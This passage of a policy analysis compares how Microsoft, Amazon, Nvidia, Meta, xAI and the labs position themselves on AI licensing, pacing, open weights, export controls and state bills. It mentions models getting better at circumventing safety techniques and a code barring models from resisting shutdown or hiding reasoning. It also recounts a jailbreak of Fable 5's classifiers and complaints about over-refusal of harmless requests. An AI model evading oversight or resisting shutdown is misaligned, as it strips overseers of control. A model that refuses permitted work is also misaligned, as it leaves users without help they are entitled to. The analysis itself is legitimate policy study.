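Nvidia earns money from AI development whichever lab is ahead, so an industry-wide slowdown could hurt it more than a setback at any one customer. Open models widen its market, because every organisation that runs one needs computing power. More safety testing would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's sales. Huang told Klein that the computing devoted to evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic, but Huang has still opposed Amodei's plan.

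Meta and Nvidia disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Zuckerberg says export controls have succeeded in slowing foreign labs and should continue. The controls hold back Meta's Chinese competitors, whose open models are among the strongest rivals to its own, and do not limit the chips Meta can buy. Huang spent months lobbying to relax the controls. In January 2026 the US government began considering, case by case, applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

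If a short American lead matters as much as Zuckerberg believes, chip sales to China work against it, because they give Chinese labs more computing power. Meta and Nvidia agree on release delays and open weights, where their interests coincide, but disagree on chip exports, where their interests conflict. That doesn't make either company's argument wrong, but a shared concern for American leadership cannot explain both the agreement and the disagreement.

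In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without saying why. China had already restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. Huang resigned that month amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and Nvidia announced that a new committee of independent directors would oversee its compliance with trade rules.

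## Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX: companies with several stakes in AI

Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX also signed the July letter on open weights, but their commercial interests are less clear than Nvidia's. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to the labs, own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and sell their own models. SpaceX competes with the labs through xAI, and Google is one of its shareholders. A single rule can therefore help one part of a company's business and hurt another.

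### Microsoft's 2023 blueprint

In May 2023 Microsoft wanted developers to get official permission before training the most capable models, a requirement Anthropic still does not ask for. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023) endorsed the licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate the week before and described how it might work.

Existing law would cover most uses of AI. A bank that used a model to decide on mortgages, for example, would still have to obey laws against discrimination. But developers of the most capable models would need licences to train and deploy them. They would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have experts from inside and outside the company test the model before release. The amount of computation would determine which models needed a licence until the regulator could define the dangerous capabilities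 directly.

The data centres would need licences too, mainly so that the regulator could enforce the rest of the rules. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. They might also have to report any use of computing power large enough to be a frontier training run, which would make it hard to train a frontier model in secret.

Smith borrowed part of this from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. He proposed three such duties for AI. Developers would have to know which cloud their models ran on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was. AI-generated videos and recordings would have to be labeled so the public knew that AI had produced them.

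Smith wanted "safety brakes", like those in elevators, for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Developers would have to build in a way to shut the system down, and operators would have to test it regularly. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator could step in if the built-in brake failed.

Smith raised the objection that a system more capable than people might get around the brakes. He replied that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to evade human oversight. Those were 2023 models, and Anthropic has since told investors that its models are getting better at circumventing some safety techniques. The second brake now looks like the more valuable part of the proposal, because the data centre's operator could use it without relying on the model to comply.

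Microsoft was well placed to meet these requirements. It already ran a data centre in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Fortune (2023) reported fears that licensing would let large corporations shape the rules in their own favour. Smith wrote that smaller operators could also qualify for a licence, and that developers would have several cloud providers to choose from.

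### Whether Microsoft still wants licences

In September 2023 Microsoft went beyond its own paper and backed a specific plan in Congress. Smith (2023) told senators that the company supported the framework proposed by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

Smith was still asking for rules in July 2026, but milder ones. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that officials were right to act on an urgent security risk and that frontier models need assessment before release. He objected that the government had only one tool and had published no criteria for using it, which he called "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He advised officials not to be "heavy-handed". He was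 also concerned about customers, since foreign buyers will avoid American AI if they think Washington might cut off the supply.

| Subject | Microsoft in 2023 | Microsoft's leaders in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful models | Licences to train and deploy them | Assessment before release, evaluators inside the labs |
| Data centres | Licences, with checks on customers | Clear rules and a reliable supply for customers |
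| Stopping a system | Brakes required by law in critical infrastructure | An "emergency brake" and controls outside the model |
| Who sets the standards | A new government agency | Government, with industry standards where existing ones fall short |

In 2023, Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI. He took a different tone on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing. He wrote that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported, supported embedded evaluators. He also wanted other countries, industries and universities to have a say, so that a few companies would not govern the technology alone.

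A day later Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own model development, published a 37-page draft code of conduct, which is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code bars those models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also bars them from widening their own goals, and Microsoft says it would give up some generality and autonomy to keep control (Huxiu, 2026, *微软开始强调“人类控制权”*). These promises cover Microsoft's own products, and the company can revise them.

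Suleyman was less definite about commitments to other companies. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that labs should coordinate and disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", but would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. He pointed out that nobody had settled who the neutral evaluators would be, what access they would have or when they would start. He also dismissed Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction as "not really a helpful frame". He seems to object to the number more than to the worry behind it, because he has also warned of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization", as TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reported.

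None of this is a call for licences. Microsoft has stopped pressing for them, though its leaders did not renounce the idea in their main statements of 2026. One possible reason is that Microsoft would now have to apply for a licence itself. Its contract with OpenAI used to bar it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported, so a licensing requirement for frontier models would have applied mostly to OpenAI. By April 2026 Suleyman was saying that "We must deliver the absolute frontier", and aiming to do so by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

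The timing fits, but OpenAI also stopped calling for licences, without any such change in its contract. A federal government hostile to regulation could explain both retreats.

### Control over the model, and control over the customer

Nadella gave his fullest account of safety in October, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He compares a model to an employee with access to sensitive systems, who could make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. Companies already limit that risk by checking the employee's identity, restricting what the employee can open, and keeping logs. Nadella wants the same for models, with controls outside the model so that it cannot tamper with them. He accepts that models can test one another, but warns that a company that relies on this may end up with one black box monitoring another.

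Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" that would let authorised people stop a model in the middle of a task, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies* (Heer, 2026). This is close to the safety brake of 2023, but Smith wanted the government to require that brake, while Nadella relies mainly on good engineering and industry standards.

Nadella writes that businesses should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". That is sensible advice, but it also suits Microsoft. A bank that buys models from several labs needs a system to manage them all, and Microsoft would like to provide it. In June Nadella had warned against a world in which every company cedes value to "a few models that eat everything they see", as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reported. Fortune (2026) noted that his argument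 is good for his own business.

Because customers run the plan's controls themselves, the controls can protect a customer from the model but do little to protect the public from a customer who wants to make a weapon. Preventing that requires the developer to refuse some requests, and Nadella dislikes how Anthropic does it. He told engineers in July that Fable refuses requests "for any random thing" and asked when a creative tool had last been "so editorially controlled", according to Quartz (2026). The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic has admitted that its safeguards block more harmless requests than it intended. But Microsoft's 2023 blueprint dealt with dangerous customers directly, by requiring companies to know who their customers were, while the October essay concentrates on dangerous models.

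### Amazon and the trade associations

Amazon itself has said little about AI risk and regulation, and much of what it has said consists of promises made jointly with rivals. It joined the voluntary safety commitments that the White House arranged in July 2023, and it signed the open-weights letter three years later. In February 2025 it published a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which it promised not to deploy a model that crossed a danger threshold without suitable safeguards. These documents show which risks Amazon acknowledges, but not whether it thinks the government should be able to stop a release. Jeff Bezos's reassurances are weak evidence of the company's position, because he stepped down as chief executive in 2021.

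Companies often let trade associations speak for them on legislation. Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that companies "largely deferred" to the Chamber of Commerce and technology groups such as INCOMPAS when the industry lobbied in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. INCOMPAS's members included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Chamber said the ban would end "confusing" state and local rules. Microsoft was more open than most companies, and its head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, warned on its behalf against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

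An association needs a message that all its members can accept. They can easily agree to oppose conflicting state laws, but they disagree about whether a federal agency should be able to block a model. An association's campaign is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants. That also makes it useful to members, because a company can benefit from the campaign without having to defend it to customers, employees or the lab it has invested in.

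Amazon has more reason than most to value this. It owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model. Backing Anthropic's plan would mean siding against OpenAI and supporting a regulator's power to block Amazon's own Nova models, while opposing it would mean working against Anthropic, a major cloud customer. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, so it could not use them to make Anthropic drop the campaign.

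Amazon avoids both quarrels by saying little, but this also works in its favor. As long as Congress passes nothing, Amazon remains free to decide which models it releases and hosts, without having to argue for that freedom. It is unclear whether Amazon intends this. It may be lobbying privately for or against legislation, or it may be leaving the argument to the labs.

### Musk's support for slowing down

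Elon Musk's entire reply to Amodei's September essay was "Dario is right," with no promise about xAI. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reported that Altman promised the same day to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI.

Musk has long worried about AI's dangers. At the dinner with Zuckerberg that Lovely describes, he argued that AI was improving so quickly that it could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. He registered xAI as a company the same month.

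Musk can consistently hold both positions if he believes that someone will build superintelligence anyway and trusts himself more than the people ahead of him. He would then want everyone to slow down together, but would want xAI to catch up as long as they don't. That belief is convenient for a latecomer. OpenAI started more than seven years before xAI, and a pause in 2023 would have held back the leaders while Musk was still hiring. A rule that stops development at a set level of capability would also bind the leaders first.

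Musk also has reasons to distrust the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. He helped found OpenAI and has since sued it. In one lawsuit, which he later dropped, he cited a 2015 email in which Altman said they would "aggressively support all regulation". If Musk thinks OpenAI broke its early promises, he has little reason to let it help decide which versions of Grok need evaluation. Government testers are less of a problem for him because they do not sell a rival model. In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before deployment, McCann (2026) reported in *The New Standard*.

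xAI has fairly consistently accepted rules about catastrophic risk and resisted rules about data and content. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets. It signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. In 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI opposed. But SpaceX has told investors that state safety laws threaten its business, and outside graders have rated xAI's own safety practices poorly.

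### Cloud income, investments or place in the race

Cloud income explains much of what Microsoft wants. Revenue from its cloud business, Azure, grew by 40% in the first quarter of 2026, and its AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft’s CEO Just Warned the Entire AI Industry* (2026). A company with this income would want customers to use many models, foreign buyers to feel secure, and officials to publish their rules in advance. It would not obviously want the AI labs to slow down, because they are among its biggest customers for computing power.

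Microsoft's place in the race better explains its support for pacing. Slower frontier development would make Suleyman's 2027 target easier to reach, and the same reasoning applies to xAI. But Meta is also trying to catch up, and Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. Being behind therefore gives a company a reason to support pacing but evidently does not determine its position.

Amazon's investments seem the most likely reason for its caution, but they cannot fully explain it. Google owns nearly as much of Anthropic as Amazon does, yet it has published a detailed plan that differs from Anthropic's. Microsoft owns far more of OpenAI than Amazon does, and its leaders freely criticise the big labs.

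The explanation based on each company's position in the race is the easiest to test. If Microsoft or xAI reaches the frontier, pacing will start to erode its lead instead of helping it close a gap. Suleyman has already pledged that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might escape human control, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported. At the time, the company had only just won the right to build such a system.

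## Where the proposals conflict: blocking releases, open weights and self-certification

The plans of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and those that Google and Meta have published, differ considerably on what should happen to a dangerous model. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis do agree that outsiders should test the most capable models before public release, and in July 2026 Axios called their prescriptions for frontier AI "remarkably similar".

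### One model under five plans

Suppose a large American developer finishes training a model on 1 March, then learns that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The developer wants to sell access quickly and keep the weights private.

The dates below depend on the generous assumption that the institutions in each plan already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) judges that policymakers would still have to build most of what OpenAI's plan needs. The dates also depend on the developer taking 30 days to test the model and add safeguards, and an outside tester taking another 30. Hassabis proposes up to 30 days for outside review. OpenAI wants Congress to set a deadline but doesn't suggest one, and the other plans don't give a review period.

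| Plan | When the government learns of the ability | Who tests | Who can stop the release | If the developer disagrees | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Possibly not until release | Developer; an independent evaluator at intervals | An agency, on listed grounds, mostly after release | It can go to court | 31 March (assumed) |
| OpenAI | 31 March (assumed) | Developer, then CAISI | Only the developer | It can release anyway, but must publish its response | 30 April (assumed) |
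| Google | Before release, through early access | Developer; possibly government agencies | Not specified | Not specified | 31 March (assumed) |
| Hassabis, once testing is compulsory | 31 March (assumed) | Developer, then the standards body | The standards body | Not specified | 30 April (partly assumed) |
| Meta | 1 February (assumed) | Government, on unfinished copies; developer | The developer's own board | Does not arise | 31 March (assumed) |

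Of the three labs, Anthropic asks for the strongest government powers, yet its framework would allow one of the earliest releases. The developer would have to publish a system card when it released the model, and the agency might first learn about the model's hacking ability from that card. An independent evaluator would review the developer's twice-yearly risk reports, but the framework would not require a new evaluation before each release. If the evaluator later found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could bar the developer's next models and, in extreme cases, restrict this model.

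In his June essay, Amodei describes a stricter system in which a qualified third party must test the model and the government can block deployment based on the results. If the test must come before deployment, the earliest deployment date moves to 30 April, again based on the assumed test times.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would receive the model on 31 March and have until 30 April to test it. If its staff found on, say, 20 April that users could get around the safeguards, they would recommend a fix. The developer could release the model without the fix, provided it published the finding and its response.

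Google's plan does not require an outside test at this stage. The developer would attest on 31 March that it had followed its own safety framework, and could release the model that day. Google also wants developers to tell the government about models that advance the state of the art in areas sensitive for national security, and to give it early access to them. Officials would then probably know about the hacking ability before the public, but Google does not propose letting them block the release. Assuming the last yearly audit took place in February, an auditor might not look at the release for eleven months.

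Meta's plan would give officials the most warning. If a training checkpoint from 1 February already showed the ability, they would have about two months to repair critical systems. However, they would have an unfinished model, so they could not properly test the safeguards on the final product.

Congress could combine these plans. Developers could share checkpoints under a law that also lets an agency block a release. If outside testers worked alongside the developer's own staff from 1 March, the earliest release date would be 31 March under all five plans. The companies therefore disagree about delay partly because they disagree about when testing should start.

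Publishing the weights would change the example much more, because an agency can order a company to switch off a model running on its own computers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Anthropic's framework relies heavily on remedies after release, so it would protect the public poorly against a dangerous open model unless the agency had already barred the developer for an earlier violation. Hassabis's plan suits this case better because it would require open models to pass the test before release.

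### The real case of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026, when none of these rules were in force. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to secure their own software. The programme had about 50 members before Anthropic expanded it in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

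Anthropic released two successors on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

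Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations had also spent thousands of hours attacking the models. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a whole class of forbidden tasks.

Three days after the launch, the government applied export controls to both models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

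Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the finding is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

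The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days away. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described a standard that another developer could not prepare for when he wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

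President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the suspension. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the order's voluntary framework might still become the basis for more substantial oversight. Officials used a different law to take the model off the market.

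Anthropic's own framework would probably not have supported that decision. It requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, which rules out Amazon, a large shareholder. In the version with the tightest limits, the agency could have acted only if an independent evaluator had found that Fable, with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. These limits would have spared customers a needless suspension if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but delayed an urgent response if the officials were right.

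The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests were sound, because weaker models could already do the same work. An agency could cite a published scale like this as grounds for acting, though developers would have helped decide which jailbreaks count as serious.

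Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written review process. In August, ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. Axios had counted two interventions by mid-July, which supports ARI's complaint about the criteria better than its claim that the interventions were regular.

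### Whether a month's delay costs the American lead

Zuckerberg's objection to a fixed review period depends on the size of the American lead over China. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Meta's essay gives no figure but implies that the lead exceeds a few months only in some cases. Each estimate suits its author's policy, since a longer lead leaves room for the pacing Amodei wants, while a shorter one makes any delay look reckless.

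How much review shortens the American lead over China depends on whether development continues during the review. Suppose the lead is six months, and each American model waits a month for review while its developer trains the next one. Every American model then reaches the public a month later, so the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, however many models are reviewed. If development had to stop for a month at each review, the lead would shrink by a month each time, leaving two months after four reviews. With a lead of *L* months, a delay of *d* months per review and *n* reviews, the remaining lead is *L* − *d* if development continues and *L* − *nd* if it stops, assuming China's pace does not change.

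The five plans in the example mainly delay releases. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's later proposals, which would also slow the use of new models in research. Delaying a release could still slow development indirectly, because the developer would lose income and user feedback.

Delaying a release can also slow foreign competitors, to the extent that they catch up by copying released models. Zuckerberg stresses how quickly developers copy one another, and he defends distillation, but a Chinese lab cannot train on the outputs of a model it has no access to.

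Anthropic's experience is the nearest thing to a test of whether a delay makes a company fall behind. It kept its Mythos models from the public for about two months, twice the delay that worries Zuckerberg. According to Axios, when Anthropic released Fable, it reported that the model beat OpenAI's and Google's on every benchmark. Those companies are generally closer competitors than the Chinese labs, so Anthropic evidently did not fall behind during the wait, at least on the benchmarks it chose. One company's delay is still weak evidence about a national rule, because other American labs were free to release their models in the meantime.

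Researchers could settle more of this by measuring how long Chinese labs take to match each American model on tests that neither side has seen. They would need to measure from both the end of training and the public release. If Chinese models caught up a fixed time after release, however long the release had been delayed, copying would be the main route and a month's review would barely shorten the American lead. If the interval was fixed from the end of training instead, Chinese labs would be advancing independently, and a month's review would take a month off the lead. Whether that loss was acceptable would then depend on the length of the lead and on what the review prevented.

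### Whether open weights make society safer

Fable and Mythos 5 show how much a model's safety can depend on systems outside it. Anthropic runs Fable's classifiers and looks for patterns of misuse on its own service. If it published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without either protection. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone with the weights could weaken those refusals by training it further. Publishing Fable's weights would therefore give attackers something close to Mythos 5.

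The developer would also no longer be able to repair its safeguards. Anthropic could block Amazon's technique for every Fable user at once, but it could not have done so for copies on other people's computers.

Zuckerberg bases his argument on open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people can find its weaknesses and users can easily upgrade. The comparison holds for the software that AI helps to defend, but it is less convincing for the safeguards on the AI model itself. A website owner wants the repaired version of a program, whereas a criminal has no reason to install a version of a model that refuses more requests.

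Still, restricting access hinders defenders, and Zuckerberg's case is strongest on this point. Project Glasswing began with a few dozen organisations, while useful software runs in millions of places, many with no security staff. Fable's classifiers are set cautiously and also block some legitimate defensive work. Zuckerberg reports in his essay that companies dealing with incidents such as the one at Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities. In an emergency, defenders can run such a model on their own computers without a supplier's permission. He does not say in the essay how much the open models contributed, or whether a closed model would have done as well.

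Anthropic's tests after the suspension also support part of his argument. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7, has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. If models at that level can already find the flaws in Amazon's report, stopping Americans from publishing equally capable ones would do little to hinder attackers. The important dispute is therefore over abilities that open models do not have yet.

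Those abilities may not stay exclusive for long. If Amodei's estimate of how far China lags is right, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027, a period that has already begun. Because Chinese labs publish many of their strongest models, a US restriction probably gives defenders only months to prepare.

That time is more useful against some dangers than others. A company can repair a software flaw within days of learning about it. But a specialist quoted by Help Net Security expects the number of flaws to keep growing because people are producing so much new software, much of it with AI. Defenders would then need continuing access to strong models as well as a head start. Biological defenses take longer to develop and deploy. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation.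 Emergency approvals can be much faster, but distributing a vaccine to everyone still takes time. Wide access to the same AI model would therefore help an attacker sooner than a defender.

Security agencies could settle the cyber question by measuring the share of serious flaws that criminals exploit before the owners repair them, both before and after an open model reaches the level of Mythos Preview. They should look separately at small organisations. A fall in that share would support Zuckerberg, and a rise would support those who want to keep such weights private. Waiting for the equivalent evidence on biological weapons would be reckless. Researchers could instead give people without specialist training harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and let some of them use an open model with its refusals weakened. If the people using the model did no better than those with only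 ordinary internet access, the biological case against open weights would be much weaker.

### Whether developers can certify themselves

The yearly audits Google proposes would at first check only whether a developer had followed its own process. Anthropic also wants developers to certify their own compliance, but would add an evaluator who judges the danger independently.

A procedural audit would probably not have caught the weakness in Fable, which Amazon's researchers found by attacking the model. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic skipped its own procedures before the launch, so an auditor checking the company's conduct against its written policy would presumably have approved it and would have had no reason to try Amazon's technique.

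The same case shows the limits of outside testing. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours on the models without preventing the dispute. They found no universal jailbreak, which was consistent with what followed because Amazon's technique was narrow. A certificate from those testers would have been accurate, but it would not have helped officials decide what to do about the bypass. Any certification system therefore needs a way to deal with flaws discovered after release. Hassabis at least expects labs to work with his standards body on critical flaws.

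Google's main defence is that nobody has agreed on substantive standards for auditors to apply. The dispute over Fable supports this, because Anthropic and its partners had to start drafting a severity scale after the government had acted. Checking procedures is a reasonable start and can catch a company that promises a test but never runs it. But Google gives no date by which substantive audits must start, and industry representatives would sit on the board of the body that adopts the standards.

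Self-regulation is more credible when breaking the rules has consequences. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a legal study of self-regulatory organisations, describes bodies that enforce their rules through audits and control over membership, certification and market access. It recommends transparent procedures and argues that credible self-regulation can be in a frontier company's economic interest. Google cites bodies of this kind as models, noting that they enforce binding rules under the "ultimate veto" of a government agency. But Google does not specify the penalty for a false attestation or whether a company outside FARO could still sell its models, so it is unclear how much a developer would risk by breaking the rules.

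A regulator could test Google's lighter system by choosing certified models at random and giving them to independent testers who did not know the audit results. The system would be good enough if the testers rarely found a serious danger that the developer had missed or left out, but if they often did, a clean audit would be little reason to trust a model. The testers would need unrestricted access to the models, which the first auditors under Google's system would not have.

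## Where companies stood on state and federal bills in the United States

A bill forces a company to take a position on details that its policy papers can leave open, such as how often outsiders must check a developer and whether a state may require these checks.

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against critical harms, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sought civil penalties. Google, Meta and OpenAI had already promised the Biden administration that they would manage AI risks (Fortune, 2024), but the bill would have turned voluntary promises into legal duties.

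Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047. Google argued that evaluations before release and state oversight would burden developers and fragment regulation. Meta called the requirement to assess risks before release overly broad. Both wanted California to align with federal efforts, and OpenAI made a similar case in its letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill. Among the heads of large AI developers, only Elon Musk supported it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, compiled the companies' positions up to July 2025 and linked to many of their letters.

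Anthropic objected to parts of the bill's original text, and legislators softened key provisions partly on its advice. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it.

Amodei gave his account of the episode on 7 December 2026, in a long reply to a critic on X. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation of the post. Amodei says he concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that all the large companies detested it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large. He spent several weeks rereading the bill, sketched alternative versions and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and thinks he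 nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He says one investor sent Anthropic a mafia-style threat demanding that it oppose the bill outright.

He also argues that some safety advocates unintentionally helped create the anti-regulation coalition of the next two years by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it partisan on social media. This is an interested party's recollection, and it fits poorly with the veto, because Newsom rejected even the softened bill. Anthropic's objections also went beyond political tactics. When it endorsed California's next attempt in 2025, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

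The next attempt, SB 53, also by Wiener, became law in 2025. It required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed it, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. OpenAI asked California not to duplicate commitments the company had already made elsewhere.

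Some safety advocates thought SB 53 was too weak. Amodei replies that Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger, which contributed to the bill, but that Wiener had to compromise until a large company other than Anthropic was at least neutral. Amodei does not name the company. If he is right about both bills, large developers could stop a safety law in California by opposing it together, and any one of them could win concessions by offering to drop its opposition.

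### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The original text also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version that December.

Most of the recorded opposition came from associations. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, warned that the bill could restrict innovation and conflict with federal policy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Meta among its members and has ties to Google, asked Hochul for a veto. As with the campaign for a moratorium on state laws, an association's opposition is weaker evidence of Meta's or Google's position than a letter signed by the company would be. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no Anthropic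 position on the bill up to July 2025, but Amodei later named the bill among the laws Anthropic had backed, so Anthropic may have supported it only late in the process.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds a yearly safety audit by a third party. Anthropic supported the bill. Amodei claims the company played a key part in passing it and calls it the strongest such law in the country.

The Massachusetts proposal, part of a larger economic development bill, would be even stricter. It would require developers to hire independent evaluators three times a year to assess their models for catastrophic risks. After the state Senate passed its version, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" while letting innovation continue. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also supported it, according to PYMNTS's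 *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

OpenAI's policy executives wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers in August 2026, recommending a requirement like the one in Illinois and warning that "fragmented oversight" would have an "unhappy result". The two states' requirements may differ in more than the number of checks a year, which is one in Illinois and three in Massachusetts, because the Massachusetts evaluators would have to judge the danger itself as well as the company's procedures. Google also opposed the AI provisions. Legislators from the two chambers were still negotiating a final text in early September.

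### Attempts to override state law

Companies that lost in state capitals could also ask Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Google, Meta and OpenAI all asked for this kind of federal preemption in their early 2025 responses to the White House's AI action plan, though that does not mean they supported any particular bill.

The first federal preemption bill would have banned state AI regulation for ten years without replacing it with federal safety rules. Anthropic lobbied against it, and Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. Governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers also objected, and the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1.

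David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, tried again to secure preemption late in the year, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Some proposals would have replaced state laws with a narrow set of federal ones. The defence committees resisted, and in December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision.

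President Trump then turned to an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told federal agencies to look for other ways to challenge or displace such laws:

- The Justice Department was to fight them in court through a new AI Litigation Task Force.
- The Commerce Department was to evaluate existing state laws.
- Within 90 days of that evaluation, the Federal Communications Commission was to begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
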